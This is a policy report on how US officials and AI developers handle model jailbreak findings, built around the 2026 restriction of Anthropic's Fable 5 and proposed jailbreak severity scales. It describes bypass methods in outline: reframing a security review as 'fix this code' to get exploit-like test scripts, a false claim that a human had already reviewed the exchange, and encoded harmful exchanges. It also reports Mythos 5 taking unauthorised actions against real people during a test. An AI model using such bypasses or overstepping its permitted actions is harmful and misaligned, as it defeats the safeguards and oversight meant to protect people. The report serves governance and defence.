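Earlier work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for flaws in machine-learning systems often fix only part of the problem and are expensive or greatly reduce performance. Fixing a flaw in a safeguard often removes an ability that users want.

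Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited, such as ransomware, to benign, such as fixing simple or already identified bugs. The middle groups include work such as writing exploits or testing a client's defences. The legitimacy of this work depends on who is asking and with what permission, which a classifier usually can't determine from the request. Anthropic blocks the riskier part of this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

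Anthropic described the June bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Nobody can tell how hard those flaws are to find until the model has answered, so a developer told only about the request would have to choose between blocking ordinary code review and doing nothing.

For a finding like this, the developer can remove the ability for everyone, limit it to verified users, or leave it in place and watch for misuse. It would help if officials described both the behaviour they want stopped and the legitimate work they want the model to keep doing, and tested for both. If they count only blocked attacks, a model that refuses every request will pass by blocking all 300. Heron's maker could run 300 ordinary coding requests alongside the 300 attacks and show officials how many of the ordinary requests the new classifier blocks. If it blocks too many,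 the maker has a concrete reason to say that the repair would do more harm than the flaw.

### How much to hand over

Officials can disclose a finding in varying detail. The developer can comply by withdrawing the model at any level of detail, but it has fewer other options when it is told less.

| What the developer receives | Can it reproduce the flaw? | Can it fix the flaw? | Can it contest the finding? |
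|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, with settings and number of attempts | Yes | Yes, if a fix exists | Yes |
| Redacted transcript | Only if the prompts remain | Usually, if the prompts remain | Partly |
| Live demonstration | Yes, if it can record the session or find it in its logs | Yes, on the same condition | Partly, since one session says little about the success rate |
| Written or spoken summary | By guesswork | Crudely, by blocking a whole type of request | Only in general terms |
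| Bare assertion | No | No | Only on legal grounds |

A redacted transcript is still mostly useful to a developer if officials remove only the dangerous answers, such as instructions for a weapon, because the developer can use the prompts to produce them again. If officials remove the prompts, the developer has evidence of harm but no way to stop it. Researchers outside government run into the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that users who flag a bad answer in Google's products have nowhere to describe the method behind it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, screenshots of harmful answers from a universal bypass, some of them redacted, and got only an automated reply.

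Officials could also follow FLARE-AI's design and prepare different versions of a report for different readers, with full technical details for developers and fewer for public databases. Child-safety experts advised FLARE-AI's designers to have reporters send illegal material only to the proper authorities and file a report with that material removed elsewhere.

A live demonstration is a useful compromise when officials are reluctant to send a file. If they run it on the developer's ordinary service, the prompts pass through the developer's servers, and its engineers can recover them from the logs. The developer may also already have the conversation from the original test and only need help finding it, unless the laboratory used a copy of the model outside the developer's control. In that case, withholding the transcript hides little from the developer. Officials have a better reason for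 secrecy when they learned of the method by spying on someone using it. They could still repeat the method in their own laboratory and send that transcript, which may protect the source.

Sharing all the details won't always produce agreement. Longpre and colleagues point to a public test of AI flaw reporting at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference, where participants got a written description of what the model was supposed to do, filed statistically valid reports and took disputes to an independent panel. Such a panel needs the transcript and the counts as much as the developer does, because it couldn't judge much from a summary.

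## How can a developer and a government agree on how serious a flaw is?

Anthropic, Amazon and the US government spent the last two weeks of June 2026 reviewing the same report of a bypass. They agreed on a repair, but there is no public sign that they agreed on how dangerous the flaw had been. Anthropic called it minor. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

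Anthropic and US officials had no common measure of severity. In June they agreed that the government lacked clear tools for judging such incidents, according to a Politico story reported in Ukrainian by Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*. They began drafting shared criteria, which were to cover how far a bypass gets through the safeguards, which abilities it exposes and how it could affect national and economic security.

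### Tests of the bypass

Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several models less capable than Fable 5 found the same software bugs, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a bug, and all eight models Anthropic tested reproduced it: those three, GPT-5.4, and the older or smaller Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Kimi's result probably matters most for policy, because no American order can withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

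The tests are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. If Haiku 4.5 can write an exploit, the task is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. According to Moussouris of Luta Security, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known bugs and new code in which they had planted bugs. A model may have read about the known bugs during training, and people who plant bugs may choose simple ones. Neither kind is much like the unknown, hard-to-find bugs that made Mythos alarming.

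To learn whether the technique unlocks Mythos-level ability, testers would have to use it on code with bugs that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is consistent with the tasks in the report, but the company describes no trial on harder tasks and doesn't give the number of attempts for any model. The government hasn't published a trial on harder tasks either.

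### Two readings of one report

Moussouris, who read the paper at Anthropic's request, thought Amazon hadn't found a bypass. The researchers first asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that test the patches. She saw this as the everyday work of defenders, who find a bug, repair it and check the repair.

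Attackers can follow the same steps. Kahn notes that the model has to find the bugs before it can fix them, so someone who submits another person's code could learn its weaknesses from the patches. A test script can also be close to an attack, since it often has to trigger the bug in the old code to show that the new code is safe. Moussouris and the officials could therefore agree on every step of the experiment and still disagree about whether the resulting script was a test or a tool for attack.

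Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software bugs and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the restriction. But Anthropic chose her, and it had a strong interest in her answer. She told a reporter that the company wasn't paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. She also assessed only the paper, and couldn't know whether officials had other evidence.

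About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting bugs. When Moussouris wrote about the letter, she noted that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper. The letter is decent evidence of what security experts think about these tools in general, but it adds little about this bypass.

Officials have explained much less. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the administration's description of the flaw as one reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". That is a reason to trust the finder, but it does not establish how much harm the flaw could do. An official gave Axios a more substantial argument, about the power of the model behind Fable's safeguards. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to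 write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a remark that the NSA had Mythos breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". On this view, a flaw with harmless results could still be a warning that worse requests might get through.

That is a reasonable worry, but the government hasn't published its assessment, so nobody outside can check whether its experts tried the technique on anything harder than Amazon did. Techzine sided with Anthropic but admitted it had "very limited knowledge". Kahn reports that one official complained that Anthropic had enlisted someone the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", but the complaint doesn't address her reading of the paper.

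### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic calls the bypass minor because its classifiers have a safety margin, meaning that they also block requests that are probably harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, so a cut-off placed exactly where harm begins would let some harmful requests through. With the margin, a user who only just gets past the classifier usually reaches something harmless, and Anthropic says this is what happened with Amazon's technique.

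When safeguards block a wide margin of harmless requests, people can find more bypasses, but the typical bypass does less damage. An official who hears only that someone got past the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied could easily overestimate the danger. However, Anthropic decides where harm begins, and it benefits when a bypass stops short of that point.

According to the company, the model may still answer in the less than 1% of cases that the new classifier doesn't block, but without enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same bugs and reproduced the same exploit. Unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request, someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may now get much the same result from this weaker model. If officials were worried about the output in the report, the fix did little for security. The fix makes more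 sense if they were worried that the technique could be extended to abilities that only Fable has.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix, at least for the reported technique, but seems to have been right about the effect on defenders. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security. Anthropic hasn't said how many more it blocks, so nobody outside can weigh them against the 99%. Developers can measure how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their weapons classifiers.

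CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards is publicly known only through Anthropic's account. If the old safeguards were already "extraordinarily strong", the verdict doesn't explain why the government restricted the model with them and released it with the new ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that.

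Other outside tests don't settle the matter either. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. In July, FAR.AI searched for a universal bypass of Fable and found none, but its test didn't count narrow bypasses like Amazon's, so the result is little evidence about them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI complains that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor.

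### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that gives trusted organisations access to Mythos for defence. Scorers rate a bypass on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
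| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools already do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single software bug | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
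| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The capability gain score goes down if the attacker needs to be a good hacker to use the model's output, and the ease of weaponization score goes down if the attacker needs to be good at prompting AI models.

The scorers add up the four numbers, and a table converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

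Capability gain counts for more than the other axes. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which scorers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, because the model has revealed a critical unknown bug in widely used software, because the developer can't fix the flaw soon, or because the bypass is worse when combined with others. Mitchell (2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

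### Scoring an invented finding

The fictional model Heron refuses to write attack code, but a government laboratory discovers that it will if the user asks for a test of a patch. The laboratory and Heron's maker score the finding together.

They start with capability gain. They collect 20 recent software bugs and try to get working attack code for each one, from Heron with the bypass and from four widely available models. Heron succeeds on 12 and the best of the others on 5. That is a real gain, but only an expert could tell which of Heron's 20 attempts work, which lowers the score under Anthropic's draft. They agree on a score of 2 out of 4.

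They try the technique on other types of bug and find that it works on only one type, though on many examples of it. They give it 1 for breadth, because a technique that works on a single bug would score 0. Heron usually complies within a few tries, but the user has to write a convincing patch each time, so they give it 2 for ease of weaponization. The laboratory needed four months of specialist work to find the technique and has told only the maker, so they give it 0 for discoverability.

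The total is 5. Suppose the table puts this at CJS-1. The developer then admits that users could combine the technique with another unfixed bypass to attack more types of software, and the two sides agree to raise the finding to CJS-2.

Six weeks later, someone posts the prompt online. Discoverability rises from 0 to the maximum, which may push the finding up another level. Then a rival company releases an open model that writes all 12 attacks without a bypass. Capability gain falls to 0, so scoring stops and the finding drops to CJS-0, even though Heron hasn't changed and anyone can now look up the prompt.

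The two sides are most likely to disagree about the first number. Officials might say the gain deserves a 4 because 20 ordinary bugs are too easy a test and Heron without safeguards can exploit bugs no other model can. The maker would reply that nobody has shown that the bypass unlocks that ability. The scale can't resolve this, but it narrows the disagreement to one number, which the two sides can test by adding harder bugs.

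The dispute in June was largely about this number. If Anthropic's tests are right, the capability gain was zero, which makes the bypass CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. An official who measured against what Mythos can do might have given it a high score. It is awkward that Anthropic drafted a scale on which its own incident would rate zero, though the same rule would apply to its competitors. Moussouris's reading could also hurt the company as well as help it. If nobody can fix a bypass without damaging ordinary code repair, that is a reason to raise its rating under Anthropic's own list.

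### Lessons from scoring software bugs

Software security has had a common scale for rating flaws for nearly two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each bug from 0 to 10, so that software makers, security teams and regulators can discuss how bad it is in the same terms. Anthropic cites CVSS as a precedent.

Organisations ran into trouble when they used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first. According to Resilient Cyber, CVSS rates a bug's severity without considering whether attackers are using it, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet or whether an attack can be automated. Research published by the ACM, a computing society, found that choosing which bugs to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that takes such circumstances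 into account.

A newer score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will use a given bug within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that its third version let organisations cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy required. However, EPSS does not account for how important the affected system is to its owner.

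Anthropic's draft avoids part of the CVSS problem. Its scorers compare a bypass with the tools attackers have at the time, and two of its axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, partly reflect how likely an attack is. But scorers have to judge those two axes themselves, whereas EPSS uses data on real attacks. The equivalent data for AI models is mostly in developers' logs and perhaps in intelligence agencies' files. A score based on evidence of misuse would therefore require developers and governments to share what they have seen.

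The draft also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems, where the same bypass is a much bigger problem. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft similarly wants people to judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access. Judging severity this way is harder for a government that restricts a whole model than for a company that runs one chatbot, because the government has to consider every place where customers use the model.

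Resilient Cyber also objects that a scale run by the companies it rates will lack credibility, as bug scores would if software makers rated their own bugs. Its author wants an independent body to take over the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The objection is fair, though he has a stake in it as a founding member of OWASP's own project for scoring AI flaws, which is still at version 0.8.

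### Revisions and rivals since July

The industry scale has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, which released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Anthropic is a founding member, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two proposals strikingly similar, though the publication couldn't confirm that Anthropic contributed to the new one. The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and groups them into severity and likelihood. Capability gain is again the dominant axis. A zero means that the bypass offers nothing beyond existing models and tools and that the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies, though the Forum stresses that such a bypass isn't necessarily harmless.

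A capability gain of 3, the top of the Forum's scale, means that the bypassed model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards. Officials could use the scale to score their concern about Fable, because it calls for comparing the bypassed model with Mythos as well as with its competitors. Using the scale would also have required the harder test that nobody has published.

Some scales treat the same facts in opposite ways. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, explains its formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

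Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3F + 0.3D)

In 0DIN's score, V is the share of tested companies whose models the technique works on, M is the share of tested models it works on, F is how well it transfers to other subjects, and D is how dangerous the answers are. Each runs from 0 to 1. A technique that works on every tested company's models earns 4 of the 10 points for that alone. On Anthropic's scale, the rating moves towards zero if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. 0DIN's approach suits a programme that looks for widespread weaknesses, but Anthropic's is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict a single model, since the restriction achieves little if attackers can switch to another.

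CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, before Anthropic's draft. It wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce an attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and then score the bypass. They would rate how many kinds of request it unlocks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can get hold of the technique. The proposal adds an axis, depth, for whether the bypass works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Officials would then match their response to the score, with options ranging from a patch to access for verified users only to a shutdown. If the agencies had done this in June, they would have run much the same comparison as Anthropic, and critics couldn't have dismissed the result as coming from the company under restriction.

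As of early December 2026, neither the Forum's scale nor CNAS's proposal seems to have shaped official decisions. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its scale before then. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House says it has discussed its own framework for judging the cyber risks of AI models with OpenAI and Anthropic but won't publish the details. The columnist defends the secrecy, partly because what the government learns about hacking abilities is strategically valuable. That is a good reason to keep test results private but a much weaker reason to hide the criteria. A developer can give a bypass a low rating on the Forum's scale and still not know whether officials will restrict the model because of it.

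## How do governments and AI companies share vulnerability information now?

The US and British governments already send AI companies detailed reports of flaws in their models, mostly when a company has invited government testers to examine them. The testers work under voluntary agreements. Companies also send information to governments, and California and the EU require some of that reporting.

| Channel | Who tells whom | What | When | Does a law require it? |
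|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing with CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Government testers tell the developer | Bypasses and software bugs | As they find them | No |
| Early access under the June 2026 executive order | Developers show officials a model; officials share assessments "as appropriate" | The model and its hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
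| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Companies and agencies tell each other | Software bugs | Continuously | No |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June 2026 | Anthropic tells the US government | Significant bypasses and new safeguards | "Quickly" | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal teams and auditors tell the company's board | Failures in the company's controls | First board review due by 31 January 2027 | No |
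| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies tell each other | Flaws, threats and worrying abilities | As they arise | No |
| California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act | Developers tell the government | Serious incidents | Within 15 days in California, "without undue delay" in the EU | Yes |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST, its parent agency. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

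CAISI and the AI Security Institute have published little about what they found in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are each a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The companies chose what to include in those posts and benefit from looking responsive. But the agencies endorsed the posts, and NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements".

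OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of this sharing. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown software bugs. The bugs at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

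The fix was probably quick partly because of the kind of flaw. The attack needed several steps to work in sequence, so OpenAI could stop it by repairing one of them, and two of the steps relied on ordinary bugs. Work on weaknesses in safeguards took longer. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports and, depending on the report, changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. OpenAI does not say how long any of these repairs took.

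Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both bodies, which it describes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic patched this flaw. They also built a universal bypass that encoded harmful exchanges to disguise them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because blocking that one technique would have left similar ones open. An automated system produced another universal bypass by improving a weaker one step by step. Anthropic was still using that bypass to improve its safeguards when it published the post in September 2025.

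These bypasses were broader than the one Amazon found in Fable 5, but there is no public record of any official restricting a model because of them. One good reason for the difference is that Claude Opus 4 was far less capable at hacking than Mythos, so a hole in its safeguards could do less damage. The findings also reached Anthropic differently. In 2025 the testers had the classifiers' scores, unprotected versions of the models and Anthropic's internal documents, and they were in daily contact with its engineers during critical periods. Amazon's chief executive reported the June 2026 finding to the Treasury Secretary, outside any testing agreement. The Commerce Department already had a technical channel to Anthropic through CAISI, but nobody has said publicly whether officials tried to use it before Lutnick sent his letter.

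A company can also close such a channel. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute could still find flaws after the release, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before people used the model. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic had since paused some outside cyber evaluations, which may explain the decision. The US government's limits on who could use Mythos 5 don't explain it well, because the institute had still been allowed to test that model.

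### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the restriction, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up two ways of sharing information. Section 3 covers access to new models, and section 2(d) covers software bugs.

Section 3 required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these organisations, which get the model early to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be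 well before the public does.

The order sets confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements to protect what developers hand over, but it offers them much less in return. Officials are to test models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark and share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. A developer could learn from an assessment how dangerous its model would be without safeguards, which is part of what Anthropic lacked in June. It wouldn't learn how someone got past the safeguards, and the order has no provision for what officials should do if they find a bypass during the 30 days.

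A developer couldn't enforce even the sharing of assessments, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights against the government. Under section 3(c), the access provisions don't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But the order leaves existing legal powers alone, and the Commerce Department used its export control powers to impose the June restriction. A company could reasonably have read the order as a promise of voluntary cooperation, yet Anthropic needed a licence ten days after the order.

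CAISI, which has the best public record among US agencies of reporting flaws to developers, isn't named in the order. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI to do it. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, also wants a civilian agency in charge, so that people can see and question its work.

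### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the access framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a group of companies at the White House.

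People briefed on the meeting described some of its contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the review plan covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Various officials will carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge, so a developer may not know whom to ask about a finding.

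Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This lets officials test the safeguards the public will encounter, whereas results from an early prototype might no longer apply. But it leaves little time for repairs. Anthropic took almost three weeks to fix one narrow bypass in June. If officials reported a similar bypass in the last week of a 30-day review, the developer would probably have to delay the launch or release a model with a known weakness.

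Companies would also have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review and keep detailed logs of who uses it. These rules make sense as protection against theft, but they could slow down engineers who need the model to reproduce what officials found, unless the framework exempts them.

Smaller developers know even less. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), and some of those left out worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group in Washington, published a letter in September asking Trump to release the framework. Publishing it would at least let the companies left out learn what, if anything, the government promises to tell developers.

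### Gold Eagle and software bugs

Section 2(d) directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from searching the same software for the same bugs, check the bugs they find, and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports (White House, 2026). A senior official described a team of government and industry engineers who sort the bugs by priority and fix them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

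Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. At the launch, officials hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts thought the government had promised too much, but they also thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

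In August CISA and the Treasury added a tool that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. If a report meets CISA's requirements, the agency opens a case in VINCE, its platform for coordinating the disclosure of software bugs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA has since moved to a successor platform, VINCE-NT, which it planned to require for reports to the agency after 17 November, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*.

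The announcements don't cover weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as separate from the order's framework for frontier models. If a tester gets past a model's safeguards and the model reveals a new bug in a bank's software, Gold Eagle gives the tester a way to get the bug fixed, but no obvious way to tell the model's developer how the safeguards failed. AI companies therefore take part mainly by finding bugs in other people's software.

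### Promises and requests after the June restriction

On 30 June, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic published commitments to the US government. Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to test the model and its safeguards. When it learns of a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, it will investigate and quickly notify officials, then share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse.

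Anthropic decides which bypasses are "significant", though officials could ask it to use an agreed severity scale. Its post doesn't mention a matching government promise to notify Anthropic when officials learn of a bypass. Anthropic's commitment to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators during early testing is the one most likely to help it learn of bypasses, because those staff may hear of a flaw as soon as the evaluators find it.

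Regular contact with officials wasn't enough in June. Anthropic says it had worked closely for ten weeks with several agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, on the approach behind the executive order. The heads of all three joined the calls with Amodei on 12 June.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible cyber bypasses of Fable 5. A new team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These changes should get more findings to Anthropic early. Someone who finds a bypass could still call the White House first, though, and Amazon could already contact Anthropic directly.

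OpenAI's experience suggests that a government can restrict a model with even less paperwork. By mid-July the White House had asked the company to limit the release of its latest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Gold. Gold doesn't report the reason, or whether officials showed OpenAI any evidence.

A company may learn more from an informal request than from a formal order, because officials who want cooperation have a reason to explain themselves. But an informal request also gives the company less to contest. Lutnick at least named a legal basis in his letter, which members of Congress and law firms could examine. A request made by phone may leave no record of what officials knew or what would satisfy them.

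### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed for xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

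Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they hack into systems they shouldn't. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a way of testing.

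The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* place duties only on the companies. They don't commit the government to share its findings or to warn a company before restricting a model. The summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) doesn't mention such a commitment either, and the firm notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

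The accord could still improve what developers know about their own safeguards, because an outside auditor reports its findings to the company, which can fix the problems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If officials later restrict a model, its developer may have an independent assessment to compare with theirs, but it would not know whether the auditor tested the flaw that worried the officials.

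### Sharing between companies

In March 2025 the companies in the Frontier Model Forum also agreed to share information with each other about flaws in frontier AI, threats to it and worrying new abilities. This helps because an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a company that finds one has no other routine way to tell all its rivals. However, a government outside the agreement has no duty to share what it knows.

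The Forum can also spread what one company learns from officials. Anthropic built a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and already uses it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it will share the approach with the Forum so that other developers can build similar safeguards with the agency. The project is decent evidence that officials can help a developer improve a safeguard even when much of what they know about the subject is secret.

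### Companies' duties to report

Two laws require AI developers to tell governments about incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

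Neither duty covers most bypasses. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would not have met either definition. Anthropic's promise to report significant bypasses therefore goes further than either law, although a government can't enforce it in the same way.

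SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't require the office to tell the developer, so all of these officials could learn of a report about a company's model before the company does.

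## What do the rules for disclosing software flaws offer as a precedent?

Software makers have long relied on outsiders to report bugs in their products, and both sides follow the customs of coordinated vulnerability disclosure to do this safely. These customs show how to hand over dangerous technical details without spreading them. They don't settle what a government owes a developer before restricting a model, because they developed among people who can't take a product off the market.

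### From private report to publication

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, describe the process for handling and disclosing software flaws in two voluntary standards. *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC 29147, 2018) covers how a software maker deals with outsiders. *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (ISO/IEC 30111, 2019) covers how it handles flaws internally.

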